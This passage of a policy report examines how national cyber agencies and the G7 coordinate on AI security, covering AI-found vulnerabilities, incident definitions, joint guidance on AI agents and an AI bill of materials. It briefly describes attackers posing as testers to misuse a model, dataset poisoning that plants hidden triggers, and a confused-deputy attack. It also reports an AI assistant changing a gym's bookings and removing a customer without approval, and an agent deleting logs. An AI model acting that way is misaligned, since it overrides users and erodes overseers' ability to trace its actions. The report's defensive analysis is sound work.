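A flaw in a router is the same whether a person or a model found it, and once public it gets a CVE number like any other. The existing channels therefore suit this case much better than the other two, but they have to handle far more flaws.

The security company VulnCheck counted 100,222 CVEs for 2026 by 13 November. CVE.ICU, which counts separately, had 97,664 the next morning, against 48,150 for the whole of 2025. Google's monthly figures rose from 5,045 disclosures in January to 10,740 in August (Greig, 2026). Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI-assisted searching, according to *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026).

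Attackers exploit only about 1.4% of published flaws, according to VulnCheck, which says the share has remained stable. But if the share is stable while the total grows, the number of exploited flaws grows too. Applied to CVE.ICU's totals, 1.4% would mean about 670 exploited flaws in 2025 and nearly 1,400 so far in 2026.

Google's numbers are much lower, so it must be using different criteria. It found 141 flaws that were both disclosed and exploited between January and August, compared with 127 in all of 2025, which makes the monthly rate about two-thirds higher. About 1% of flaws discovered by AI had been exploited by July, according to *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026). For now, AI seems to help people find flaws more than exploit them, though attackers may not have caught up yet.

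Software flaws are being found faster than they are fixed. Anthropic publishes running totals for the flaws its models find in open-source software, whose maintainers are often volunteers. The May figures below come from a post at Openwall (2026) that quoted the company's dashboard, and the November figures come from Anthropic (2026). The last two rows are calculated from the first two.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
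|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of patched flaws doubled, but the number still unpatched tripled. The comparison is rough because Anthropic removed many duplicates in November, according to its *About this dashboard* (2026), and because some flaws were reported too recently to have been fixed. In a less favourable outside count, VulnCheck found only 202 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger in September.

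Checking the findings is another bottleneck. By November the models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws, and outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94% of those. Anthropic had also sent 3,225 findings directly to maintainers, warning that they might include false positives, which maintainers have to read before they can dismiss them.

Coordinated disclosure was designed for fewer reports. Anthropic normally gives maintainers 90 days before it publishes, with 14 more if they are making progress, according to a VulnCheck analysis. If a national CSIRT can coordinate 50 cases a month and new cases rise from 50 to 100 a month, 300 cases will be waiting after six months. A flaw reported at that point would wait six months for its turn, twice the 90-day limit. The team could handle the most dangerous flaws first, but it would have to know which they are. Abdullahi argues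 that a severity score is no longer enough to set priorities, and that defenders also need to know what attackers are exploiting and which of their own systems are exposed. National agencies learn about exploitation from victims, so that information may be the most useful thing they can share as the number of reports grows.

Flaws are also harder to keep secret when several people are searching the same code with similar models. VulnCheck found cases in Anthropic's ledger where a patch had apparently come out before Anthropic reported the flaw, possibly because someone else had found it independently. An attacker could just as well have found it. Patches can also help attackers, who Google's researchers found were getting better at using AI to study them and work out how to exploit the flaws on machines that have not yet been updated.

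Anthropic's ledger partly addresses the problem of secrecy. For each unpublished finding, it lists a hash commitment, a short code calculated from the details. The code does not reveal the details, but anyone can use it later to check that the company has not changed them. A foreign agency can therefore see that Anthropic has reported thousands of flaws, but not whether any are in software its own ministries use.

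Attackers run similar searches but don't report the flaws they find. In its September report, Anthropic described Chinese-speaking operators whose AI agents examined network appliance software around the clock and produced more than a dozen possible unknown flaws in one month. The provider's logs may therefore also give agencies leads to flaws that no maintainer knows about.

### No agreed definition of an AI incident

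Before two agencies can exchange reports of AI incidents, they need to agree on what to report. The EU's NIS 2 directive, a cybersecurity law, defines an incident as an event that compromises the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data or services. In 2024 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, proposed defining an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm, including harm to health, critical infrastructure, property or legal rights such as intellectual property. If the event could plausibly lead to such harm but has not, the OECD calls it a hazard. The table applies both definitions to the cases above.

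| Case | NIS 2 definition | OECD definition |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage through Claude | An incident at each organisation the hackers entered, but not at Anthropic, whose systems nobody compromised | An incident, since the use of AI led to harm |
| Distillation of American models | Doubtful; extracting hidden reasoning might breach confidentiality, but asking ordinary questions would not | Probably an incident if the copying broke intellectual property law |
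| A flaw found by AI and not yet exploited | A vulnerability, not an incident | At most a hazard |

The most important gap is in the first row. A reporting duty modelled on NIS 2 would produce reports from the hacked organisations, which might not know that AI was involved, but none from the company that did know. The OECD definition covers the company's side of the case, but it is broad enough to include a hiring tool that discriminates or a medical model that gives a wrong dose, which a CSIRT can do little about.

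The OECD followed its definition with a common reporting framework in February 2025. The framework has 29 criteria, seven of them mandatory, including the kind of harm, the people affected and the system involved. Governments can use it to make their reports comparable, but using it is voluntary, and its categories are better suited to regulators looking for patterns than to security teams trying to find an intruder.

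The OECD also runs a public monitor of incidents and hazards reported in the news. The AI-generated summary in its entry on the distillation case, *US Accuses Chinese AI Firms of Systematic Theft of AI Models* (2026), first attributes the accusation to American agencies but then refers to "this industrial-scale theft" as fact. The separate AI Incident Database files the espionage campaign under press reports such as Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025). These collections are useful for counting and comparing cases, but they can't give an agency technical evidence that the journalists never had.

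### Indicators and severity scores for model behaviour

Prompts make poor indicators of compromise for a misused model because an attacker can reword them in seconds. A broader description of the misuse would also match legitimate users. The hackers in the espionage case, for example, said they were security testers, as real testers do. AI companies therefore look for patterns across many requests, using classifiers, which are programs trained to recognise misuse. A classifier that relies on one company's account data or on the internal workings of its model would be difficult to share with another company, let alone with a foreign CSIRT.

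Agencies and companies can at least use the same names for what attackers do. MITRE, which also runs the CVE system, maintains ATT&CK, a numbered catalogue of hacking techniques, and ATLAS, a similar one for attacks on AI systems. An ATLAS number identifies a method of attack, much as a CVE number identifies a flaw. MITRE publishes ATLAS in STIX form, so it works with the agencies' existing tools. But an analyst can't search for a technique the way they would search for an address.

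Both catalogues are incomplete. The distillation advisory used ATLAS to classify the activity that agencies had seen, but reported four techniques that ATLAS did not include: evading regional and subscription limits with pooled accounts, routing requests through a central system, automatically stripping identifying data, and choosing among routes by cost.

Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, found a more basic problem with ATT&CK, which has no entry for an AI agent linking techniques together and deciding what to do next. They studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and all 13,873 actions they recorded fitted somewhere in the catalogue. But the group behind the espionage campaign, which they considered the most dangerous, stood out because it had used an AI agent in this way. It had used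 only 30 techniques, and dozens of medium-risk users had used at least as many. Anthropic said in June that it was discussing changes with MITRE.

An agency receiving a report also wants to know how serious it is. For software flaws, it can use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, a scale from 0 to 10 that FIRST maintains. There is no agreed scale for the misuse of a model. Guru and colleagues devised one for Anthropic that runs from 0 to 100 and adds scores for the threat posed by the user, the help the model gave and the actual or possible damage. Traditional formulas for cyber risk instead multiply threat, vulnerability and impact. If a user has built working malware with a model but has no known victim, multiplying by an impact of zero gives a risk of zero, while adding still counts the threat posed by the user and the help the model gave.

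This scoring makes sense for a company deciding which accounts to investigate. It is less helpful to a foreign agency, which can't recalculate the score without the company's private data or compare it with a score from OpenAI or Google. The score was not meant to predict whether an attack would succeed, and the espionage group received the maximum of 100 although it had entered only a handful of its roughly 30 targets. To decide how urgently to respond, an agency would first need to know whether any of the targets were in its own country, but Anthropic did not publish their names.

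## Joint guidance: how agencies agree on common advice

General advice avoids most of these difficulties. An agency doesn't need a victim's consent or a company's logs to recommend testing data before training a model on it. Agencies therefore publish a lot of general advice together. Between November 2023 and May 2026, they issued at least eight joint texts on AI security, not counting the G7's work or papers by pairs of countries such as France and Germany.

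### From one agency's draft to a joint text

Usually one agency writes a draft, others comment on it, and those that are satisfied add their names. Officials call this "co-sealing", presumably after the agency seals on the cover. Each agency then publishes or announces the text in its own country.

The comments normally stay private, but in one case Australia disclosed what had changed. In October 2025 the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) published advice on AI supply chains, meaning the data, models, software and hardware that an organisation gets from others. Agencies from seven other countries then helped revise it and signed the new version, published in March 2026, according to MLex's *Seven national cybersecurity agencies revise Australian AI supply-chain risk guidelines* (2026). The Centre's summary of the changes, *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), lists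 four new sections, which cover assessing suppliers, updating risk management, quarantining data, and testing whether models perform as expected.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners advise a company that acquires a dataset to quarantine it on isolated machines, scan it for malicious content, and only then copy it to its internal systems. Their section on assessing suppliers refers readers to a Canadian guide, which suggests that Canada contributed to that section. The summary records clarifications and additions but no deletions, so readers can't tell whether a partner asked Australia to remove anything.

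France prepared its text mainly at home. According to ANSSI's *Développer la confiance dans l'IA* (2025), the agency worked with five French public bodies, including the data protection regulator and the computer science institute Inria, and foreign partners co-signed the English version. It is unclear how much the partners changed the text. Britain involved others more visibly in the first of the eight texts, the 2023 guidelines on developing AI securely. The NCSC developed them with CISA, in cooperation with industry experts and 21 other agencies and ministries, according to its *UK and US develop new global guidelines for AI security*.

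When each agency publishes joint guidance in its own country, companies hear the advice from an agency they already know. The NSA (2026) announced guidance on AI agents on 30 April 2026, saying it had joined Australia in releasing it. New Zealand's agency published the same text on 1 May as *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (NCSC-NZ, 2026). The dates probably differ because of time zones.

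### What a signature commits an agency to

An agency that signs joint guidance tells organisations in its own country that the advice is sound, but does not promise to change any law, check compliance or share information with the other signatories. In ANSSI's *Building trust in AI through a cyber risk-based approach* (2025), the signatories described their text as a contribution to discussion and disclaimed responsibility for any loss its use might cause.

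Companies are also free to decide how to use the joint advice. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) only encouraged operators of critical infrastructure and others to review the advice. Australia and its partners let each organisation decide which supply-chain measures to prioritise.

Agencies rely on persuasion partly because they have few other means. SC Media's *Joint alerts are the flip side of persistent engagement strategy* observes that the American agencies neither make nor regulate most of the software they worry about. Joint guidance saves a company with offices in Sydney, London and Toronto from reconciling three sets of advice. It also shows a software maker that several governments, which may all be its customers, want the same thing.

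Signing joint guidance may still constrain an agency a little. The risk analysis by ANSSI and its partners builds on the 2023 guidelines, and the NSA's advice on data builds on a text from the year before. An agency that contradicted advice it had signed would have to explain why. But most of the recommendations are general enough that contradictions should be rare.

### Who signed and who did not

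The table lists the eight texts. The two from 2024 are Australia's *Engaging with Artificial Intelligence*, for organisations that use AI, and the NSA's *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, for those that install systems others developed. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is the text on industrial control systems, which run equipment such as pumps and turbines. A country counts as a signatory if at least one of its agencies signed.

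| Date | Subject | Lead | Signatory countries | G7 countries absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Secure development of AI systems | UK, with the US | 18: Australia, Canada, Chile, Czech Republic, Estonia, France, Germany, Israel, Italy, Japan, New Zealand, Nigeria, Norway, Poland, Singapore, South Korea, UK, US | None |
| January 2024 | Using AI systems securely | Australia | 11: Australia, Canada, Germany, Israel, Japan, New Zealand, Norway, Singapore, Sweden, UK, US | France, Italy |
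| April 2024 | Deploying AI systems developed by others | US (NSA) | 5: the Five Eyes | France, Germany, Italy, Japan |
| February 2025 | Cyber risks to AI systems | France | 19: Canada, Estonia, Finland, France, Germany, Greece, India, Ireland, Italy, Luxembourg, Malta, Netherlands, Norway, Poland, Singapore, Slovakia, Slovenia, South Korea, UK | Japan, US |
| May 2025 | Security of AI data | US (NSA) | 4: Australia, New Zealand, UK, US | Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan |
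| December 2025 | AI in industrial control systems | US (CISA) and Australia | 7: Australia, Canada, Germany, Netherlands, New Zealand, UK, US | France, Italy, Japan |
| March 2026 (Australian original October 2025) | AI supply chains | Australia | 8: Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, UK, US | France, Germany, Italy |
| May 2026 | AI agents | Australia | 5: the Five Eyes | France, Germany, Italy, Japan |

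Only the British-led guidelines of 2023 have signatories from every G7 country. Only the United Kingdom signed all eight texts; the other four Five Eyes countries signed seven each, Germany four, Japan three, and France and Italy two each. France and Italy have not signed any text led by Australia or the United States since the 2023 guidelines.

The two texts with the longest lists were published around international summits. Britain released the 2023 guidelines weeks after hosting the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, and France presented its risk analysis at the AI Action Summit in Paris. A host government has an obvious reason to collect as many names as it can, and the summit gives partners a deadline. The texts not tied to a summit list between four and eleven countries.

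It is hard to tell why an agency has not signed a joint text. The British government refused to sign the political declaration at the Paris summit, but the NCSC signed ANSSI's risk analysis, so an agency can sign independently of its government's position. The American government also refused to sign the declaration, and no American agency signed the analysis. This may have been a political decision, but agencies from Australia, Japan and New Zealand did not sign the analysis either. Canada's absence from the May 2025 text on data looks accidental, since Canada signed the texts before and after it. The NSA signed the supply-chain text but CISA did not, and neither has explained why.

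The repeated absence of France and Italy is more likely to have a reason. They may not have been invited, since the Five Eyes agencies already work together daily, in English and on secure systems, and five countries can presumably clear a draft faster than eighteen. France's ANSSI may also prefer its own advice, since it published recommendations on generative AI in 2024.

American agencies seem less central to guidance on AI than to warnings about specific threats. *Who Coordinates U.S. Cyber Defense?* (Canbaz, Otal and colleagues, 2025) examined nine joint advisories issued between November 2024 and August 2025 and linked every pair of agencies that had signed the same one. CISA and the FBI were each linked to all 40 other agencies, and the NSA, Australia's agency and the NCSC were each linked to 38. The researchers acknowledge that this is partly an artefact of the sample, because all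 nine advisories came from CISA's archive. A single advisory with many signatories can also dominate the results. Since *n* signatories form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, the Salt Typhoon advisory, with 23, would account for 253 of the 442 links.

Canbaz and colleagues warn that coordination on a topic could suffer if American agencies withdrew from it, as they largely did from election security. Guidance on AI is probably less vulnerable, because Australia led or jointly led four of the eight texts and France found partners in 18 countries, not including the United States. But many of the companies that most need the advice are American, and a text without an American signature may influence them less.

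### What the guidance on AI agents asks of a company

An AI agent is a system in which a language model plans and carries out actions, using other software, instead of only producing text for a person to read. The guidance on agents, the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), is the work of the six Five Eyes agencies, two of them American. They sort the risks into five groups:

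- agents with more access than they need
- poor design and configuration
- unexpected behaviour
- failures that spread through connected systems
- difficulty in tracing what caused an action

They give an example of each and arrange their recommendations in the same four stages as the 2023 guidelines: design, development, deployment and operation.

In one example, a company lets an agent approve purchases and write to suppliers. For convenience, it gives the agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews that access only once, when it installs the agent. An attacker who breaks into a minor tool that the agent uses can then use the agent's access to change contracts and approve payments. Security specialists call this a "confused deputy" problem, because a trusted program misuses its authority on somebody else's behalf. The logs look normal because they show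 only actions the agent had permission to take.

A company that followed the guidance would give each agent its own cryptographic identity and list it in a register, and its systems would block any agent not on the list. The systems would also check the agent's permission at each action, so that permission granted at installation would not be enough to authorise a payment months later. One agent would read contracts and another would make payments, and neither could extend its own permissions. For high-stakes actions, the agencies recommend approval by a person as well as by more than one agent.

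They also recommend that agents have no write access to logs. In another of their examples, a malicious insider tells an agent to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent has access to do both, so it installs the patch and deletes the evidence. Without write access, it could not have deleted the logs, even if it saw nothing wrong with the request.

These measures seem inconsistent with the agencies' main recommendation, to use AI agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. A company that followed it literally would never let an agent approve payments. However, the agencies acknowledge that agents already operate in critical infrastructure and defence. Much of the detail is probably meant for organisations that will give agents important work despite this recommendation.

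Some recommendations are also much easier to carry out than others. Separate credentials and protected logs are established practice for human employees and ordinary software. But the agencies want developers to make AI agents' reasoning visible with interpretability tools, which are meant to show how a model reaches its decisions. They admit elsewhere in the guidance that this reasoning can be opaque and that security tools for agents have gaps.

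NSA's *AI Data Security* (May 2025) has a similar weakness. The agencies recommend digital signatures, which let a buyer confirm that nobody has altered a dataset since its publisher signed it, but can't show that the data were clean to begin with. They therefore suggest that buyers demand a formal certificate that a dataset or model is free from known compromised data. But about 250 doctored documents can be enough to plant a hidden trigger in a language model, so a supplier could overlook them and sign an inaccurate certificate in good faith.

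### The Five Eyes statement of June 2026

On 22 June 2026 the heads of the same six agencies addressed company leaders directly. In the Five Eyes' *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026), they wrote that they expected frontier models to exceed the industry's expectations and transform both attack and defence. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they added. The signatories were:

- Stephanie Crowe, Australia
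- Rajiv Gupta, Canada
- Catriona Robinson, New Zealand
- Richard Horne, United Kingdom
- Nick Andersen, acting director of CISA, United States
- David Imbordino, head of cybersecurity at the NSA, United States

They asked leaders to take five practical steps:

1. Remove unnecessary access and external connections, and isolate systems that don't need to be exposed.
2. Install security updates faster.
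3. Deal with old systems that no longer receive support.
4. Limit who can get into critical systems, and require strong authentication.
5. Test plans for responding to a break-in, on the assumption that one will happen.

They also urged organisations to use AI to defend themselves. NCSC-NZ, New Zealand's agency, announced the statement in *Leaders of Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Call to Action* (2026) and added that it was using frontier models itself and working with their providers.

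The claim about months is hard to test because the six officials gave no evidence for it and did not say exactly what would happen by when. Later figures partly support it. Google's monthly count of newly disclosed software flaws roughly doubled between January and August 2026, but attackers were still exploiting about the same small share of published flaws in November, according to VulnCheck.

One could object that security specialists have recommended all five of the statement's steps for years. The heads of the agencies had already acknowledged this, writing that the actions "are not new, but are now urgent". Critics raised a similar objection to the 2023 guidelines, which SiliconANGLE's *Cross-government cybersecurity best practices announced for safer AI development* (2023) called "a curious collection of common sense suggestions".

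Their reply is good, at least for security updates. Suppose a company installs each update 30 days after publication, and attackers need 20 days to work out how to exploit the flaw it fixes. The company is exposed for 10 days. If AI cuts the attackers' time to one day, the company is exposed for 29 days. To get back to 10 days of exposure, it would have to install each update within 11 days.

Faster updates don't protect against a flaw that attackers exploit before an update exists. The other steps are more useful in that case. An attacker can't reach a system that has no outside connection, and a company that has rehearsed its response may contain an intruder before they do much damage.

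A better criticism is that security managers who already agreed with the statement would learn very little from it. It contains no numbers. The officials told companies to speed up their updates, but not whether critical systems should have them within a month, a week or a day. They also told companies to set priorities, which matters more as the number of flaws grows, but didn't explain how.

The joint warning may be valuable because senior managers read it too. An engineer usually knows that an unsupported server is dangerous, but only senior management can approve the money to replace it. The six officials called such systems "strategic liabilities" and asked boards to give their security staff authority and resources. Muncaster (2026), in *Five Eyes Group Issues Urgent Call to Tackle Frontier AI Threats*, described the appeal as rare. A warning from five governments could plausibly help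 an engineer get the budget approved. Muncaster also quoted two security companies that welcomed the appeal, but they sell the kind of protection the agencies were recommending.

### Evidence that organisations follow the advice

Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how many organisations follow these texts. Evidence that the advice reaches people is easier to find. Five days after CISA and its partners published their principles for industrial control systems, the American Hospital Association (2025) passed them on to its members and explained that they could apply to heating, energy and safety systems in hospitals. This is not evidence that any hospital changed its systems.

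Lawyers and customers can also press companies to follow voluntary advice. Crowell & Moring's *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026) told clients to expect growing pressure to comply with the guidance on AI agents and to document how they had addressed the risks. A law firm has an interest in making such predictions, but this one is plausible, because after a break-in a customer or a court could ask why a company had ignored the published advice of six government agencies. Buyers can also use the supply-chain guidance as a list of questions for vendors, as intended. They can ask for a machine-readable list of an AI system's components too, for which the G7 agencies have a voluntary template.

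The agencies keep referring organisations to the guidance on agents. In July, the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) urged organisations to read it. It repeated the advice in August, after an AI assistant altered a gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had not approved either change, according to GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026), and the assistant could not put the customer back. The agency pointed out that its guidance had described this kind of behaviour, in which an agent achieves its goal through a loophole. There is no sign that the gym or the assistant's developer had read the guidance.

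Companies have not always followed older advice. The Salt Typhoon hackers, for example, succeeded partly because companies had not installed old updates. Agencies with supervisory powers could learn more about compliance with the AI texts by asking about them in audits. Germany's BSI is a regulator, so it is much better placed to do this than the NCSC, but it has signed only half of the eight texts.

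## The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group and its list of AI components

Germany's BSI and Italy's ACN led the drafting of a template for listing the parts of an AI system. All seven G7 agencies wrote it in the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group, where the heads of the agencies meet, and published it in May 2026 in collaboration with the European Commission.

### A new chair every year

Italy initiated the group during its G7 presidency in 2024, and the group first met in Rome that May, according to ANSSI's *The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group*. The country holding the presidency chairs the group. In 2025, Canada split the role between an official from CSE, its signals intelligence agency, and one from Public Safety Canada, a government department. ANSSI took over on 1 January 2026. The members decide by consensus, so any member can keep a sentence out of a joint text.

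Each chair has less than a year to complete its work. Canada hosted the group's main meeting in mid-May 2025 and France hosted it on 27 May 2026. Both planned a second meeting in the autumn to finish the work before handing over the chair. Members who agree on a new project in May therefore have about half a year before the next chair can choose different priorities. France kept AI and post-quantum cryptography on the agenda but replaced Canada's work on connected devices with work on telecommunications and small businesses.

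The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security reported that members agreed in Ottawa in 2025 to explore joint technical advisories, which could have taken the group beyond general advice to warnings about particular attackers. A year later, the group commended two results of Canada's presidency, the AI template and advice on post-quantum cryptography. Neither warns of a specific threat, and the members did not mention joint advisories in their declaration. The plan seems to have been dropped, though members may still be discussing it in private.

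German and Italian experts started drafting the AI template under Canada's chairmanship and finished it under France's. The work continued through the change of chair because Germany and Italy led it throughout. Continuity therefore depends a lot on whether an agency is willing to keep a project going after the chair changes.

In its declaration, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) named the United States as chair for 2027 but did not specify which American agency will fill the role. Of the group's AI projects, the component lists are probably the least likely to be dropped, since CISA led work on general software lists in the summer of 2026. It is harder to predict what an American chair would do about frontier models, because most of the leading developers are American companies and the other members want information that only those companies or the American government can provide.

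### From a discussion paper to fifty elements

A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists a program's components. When someone finds a flaw in a widely used piece of code, a company with SBOMs can search them to find which of its programs contain that code. An ordinary SBOM also applies to AI systems, since they are software, but it was not designed to record which data a model was trained on or which older model it was developed from.

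The G7 agencies began with a short paper on what a list of AI components should achieve. Canada's chairs called it "Food for Thought" in May 2025, and it appeared on 12 June as BSI's *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The paper suggested groups of information, called clusters, without defining them in detail. Experts from the member countries worked out the details in virtual and hybrid meetings between August 2025 and February 2026. They changed some of the original clusters, added others and removed a few, as the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group explained in the finished text, *Software Bill of Materials for AI – Minimum Elements*. CISA (2026) announced it on 12 May.

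The process took eleven months from the first paper to the final text. Nearly three of those months came after the experts had finished, presumably because every agency then had to approve the result.

The template has 50 elements in seven clusters. The table below fills them in for an invented chatbot called Nora, which answers customers' questions for a furniture retailer. The retailer bought Nora from a software company, which took an open-weight language model, trained it further on examples of customer service, and connected it to the retailer's order database.

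| Cluster | Elements | What it covers | Entries for Nora |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | The list itself | Author: the software company; version 1; 3 September 2026; made after the build; digital signature |
| System level properties | 9 | The whole system and how data moves through it | Nora 2.4; text in, text out; looks up orders in the retailer's database; stores conversations for 30 days |
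| Models | 13 | Each model's origin, training, limits and licence | Language model with 8 billion parameters; name of the older model it comes from; hash of the weights; weak at arithmetic |
| Dataset properties | 10 | Data from the model's whole life cycle | 40,000 old conversations with the retailer's customers, including personal data; HelpTalk 3, a public collection of questions and answers; a hash for each |
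| Infrastructure | 2 | Software and hardware needed to run the system | Software libraries; link to a list of the servers' hardware |
| Security properties | 4 | Protective measures, certificates and known flaws | Encryption; access controls; filter against manipulative prompts; link to a database of flaws |
| Key performance indicators | 2 | Security tests and reliability | Resisted 93% of attacks in one test; available 99.9% of the time |

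Someone other than the system's producer may write the list. If the software company refused to supply one, the retailer could write it, but would know much less about the training data. For some elements, including the version of a system and the hash of a model, the agencies ask whoever writes the list to state when they don't know the answer. This is sensible because a blank could otherwise mean either that there was nothing to report or that nobody had checked.

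A weakness is that developers can answer several elements, such as how they trained the model and how the system uses customers' data, with a link to a document. A person can read the document, but a program searching thousands of lists will probably get little from it. Two suppliers could follow the template equally faithfully, yet one list could be much more useful than the other. The agencies left technical implementation out of scope.

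### After someone poisons a dataset

Suppose researchers discover that an attacker has slipped 250 doctored documents into HelpTalk 3. In the 2025 experiment by Anthropic and its British partners, about that many were enough to plant a hidden trigger in models larger than Nora's. The researchers who discovered the doctored documents publish the name of the collection and the hash of the affected version.

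The retailer uses 60 AI systems and has a list for each. It searches the lists for the hash and finds two matches, Nora and a tool that sorts emails from suppliers. It can disconnect both from its databases the same day and ask the companies that made them whether they removed the doctored documents before training. Without the lists, the retailer would have to write to the supplier of every system, and many of them would have to ask their own suppliers.

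National agencies could help to spread the warning. A dataset's hash is the same in every country and doesn't identify a victim, so agencies can send it to foreign partners as they would the hash of an intruder's program. The template therefore lets them share warnings about at least one kind of AI problem through existing channels.

But the retailer will find a match only if the supplier recorded the file exactly as its publisher released it. Removing duplicate entries before training would change the hash. The retailer would then have to search for the name HelpTalk, or rely on a note from the supplier that its dataset was derived from HelpTalk.

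Tracing a dataset may also take more steps than in this example. If HelpTalk had gone into the original language model, the model's developer would have to list the dataset, the software company would have to include that information in Nora's list, and the retailer would have to receive the list. If each step has an independent 80% chance of happening, the chance of all three is 0.8³, or about 51%. At 95% per step, it is about 86%. These percentages are invented, but they illustrate why a voluntary template may work badly until most suppliers use it.

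A match would not prove that Nora contains the trigger, because the supplier might have filtered out the doctored documents. The retailer would still need somebody to test the model.

### What a list of parts can't reveal

Suppose Nora promises a customer a refund the retailer doesn't offer, or a customer gets it to reveal someone else's order. Neither failure changes Nora's components, so the list stays the same. The list may record that the supplier installed a filter against manipulative prompts and that Nora did well in a security test. A buyer can reasonably ask for this information, but neither entry guarantees that the filter will stop a trick nobody had thought of when the supplier ran the test.

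The template would have been little help against the espionage campaign run through Claude. The hackers misused the model as Anthropic had released it, so the campaign would not have changed a list of its components. The template is more relevant to distillation, because the agencies ask developers to name any models they used for it. Honest developers would do so, but a company that had used thousands of fraudulent accounts to copy a competitor's model presumably would not.

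The agencies also considered adding an element for autonomy, or how much a system decides for itself. This would help a security team estimate the damage from a break-in, since an intruder who takes over a chatbot can do more harm if it can issue refunds than if it can only talk. The agencies agreed that autonomy mattered but decided against a separate element, noting that jurisdictions might deal with it differently, for example through safety requirements. A buyer can still learn something about a system's autonomy from the entries on components and data flow. If a chatbot is connected to a payment system, the list should include that connection.

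The template's omission of autonomy was awkward in the spring of 2026. Less than two weeks before the template appeared, the agencies of three G7 countries, the United States, Britain and Canada, had published long, detailed guidance on AI agents with Australia and New Zealand. It seems more likely that the seven countries and the Commission could not agree on how to describe autonomy than that those three considered the subject covered.

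The agencies also wrote that a list is not enough on its own, and that organisations need to connect it to tools that scan for vulnerabilities and to security advisories. ANSSI, the French agency, said in *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026) that the text would probably need adapting as AI develops.

### The general SBOM guidance of July 2026

Eleven weeks later, on 29 July, CISA and 17 other bodies, from 14 countries in all, issued general advice on such lists. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) replaces an American text from 2021 and applies to all software, including AI. It leaves any extra elements for AI out of scope and refers to the G7 template in a footnote. A company should therefore start with the general list and add the G7 elements, such as those for models and data.

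The two texts define the author of a list in the same words, and both call for a digital signature, the name of the tool that made the list, and the stage of development at which it was made. CISA published a draft of the general text in August 2025, the month the G7 experts started work, so the experts probably borrowed from it. Because the texts fit together well, the maker of Nora should not have to run two separate systems.

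France and Italy both signed this American-led guidance on software, which is a little surprising because they have stayed away from American-led guidance on AI since 2023. They are evidently willing to sign technical texts from Washington, so the subject, or not being invited, looks like a likelier reason for their absence from the AI texts. NCSC New Zealand's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM) published* (2026) does not list the United Kingdom as a co-author, and there is no obvious reason for the omission, since the UK had signed all eight joint texts on AI and the G7 template.

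Both texts are voluntary, but EU law may give companies a reason to use them. The Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers of products with digital elements to include an SBOM in their technical documentation. The G7 template could also help companies meet some of their duties under the AI Act, according to Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026). European suppliers may therefore prepare much of this information anyway, while American suppliers with no European customers have less reason to unless their buyers insist.

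### The declarations of May 2026

When the heads of the agencies met in Paris on 27 May, AI was one of four priorities, along with post-quantum cryptography, telecommunications and small businesses. They wanted a shared understanding of the risks "from and to" advanced AI. In their declaration, they said that attackers use language models as weapons and that AI systems are valuable targets, which attackers might poison, steal data from or reach through a supplier. They expected more automated attacks and in response recommended basic security measures and "smart, efficient patching", starting with the most critical flaws.

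This is reasonable advice, but it resembles what the same agencies had already published elsewhere. The AI passage contains no promise to exchange test results, report incidents to one another or warn partners about a dangerous model. The heads also wrote that, "as appropriate", "regulation, policies or guidance" can help to reduce the risks, which is broad enough that a government could sign it without changing anything, whether it regulates AI or refuses to.

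Two days after the declaration, also in Paris, the G7 Digital and Technology Ministers acknowledged the agencies' work and wrote that it had informed their own discussions on AI. In their *G7 Ministerial Declaration on Digital & Technology* (2026), they promised to start talks with the OECD and members of the network of AI institutes about making different methods of assessing AI risks easier to compare. This could matter to cybersecurity agencies later, because a partner's assessment of a model is of limited use if others don't know how to interpret the result.

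The agencies planned to meet again in the autumn to finish their work before the handover, but gave no date. *G7* (2026), published in June by the French agency ANSSI, says only that the group would continue until the end of France's presidency. It is unclear whether the autumn meeting has taken place.

### Four channels for one subject

By October the G7 had four groups with some responsibility for the security of AI, one each of cybersecurity agencies, digital ministers' officials, financial authorities and diplomats. The diplomats' group is named after Ise-Shima, where Japan hosted the 2016 G7 summit.

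| Group | Members | Main interest |
|---|---|---|
| Digital and Technology Working Group | Officials working for digital ministers | AI policy and developers' practices |
| Cybersecurity Working Group | National cybersecurity agencies | Protecting networks; technical advice |
| Cyber Expert Group | Finance ministries, central banks and financial supervisors | Keeping banks and markets running during an attack |
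| Ise-Shima Cyber Group | Diplomats | How states behave in cyberspace |

The financial group has the most experience working together. It has existed since 2015 as a multi-year group, according to a US Treasury release on Compliance Alliance's website. Its chairs do not change automatically with the G7 presidency. In January 2026 they were the US Treasury and the Bank of England, according to the US Treasury's *G7 Cyber Expert Group Releases Roadmap for Coordinating the Transition* (2026).

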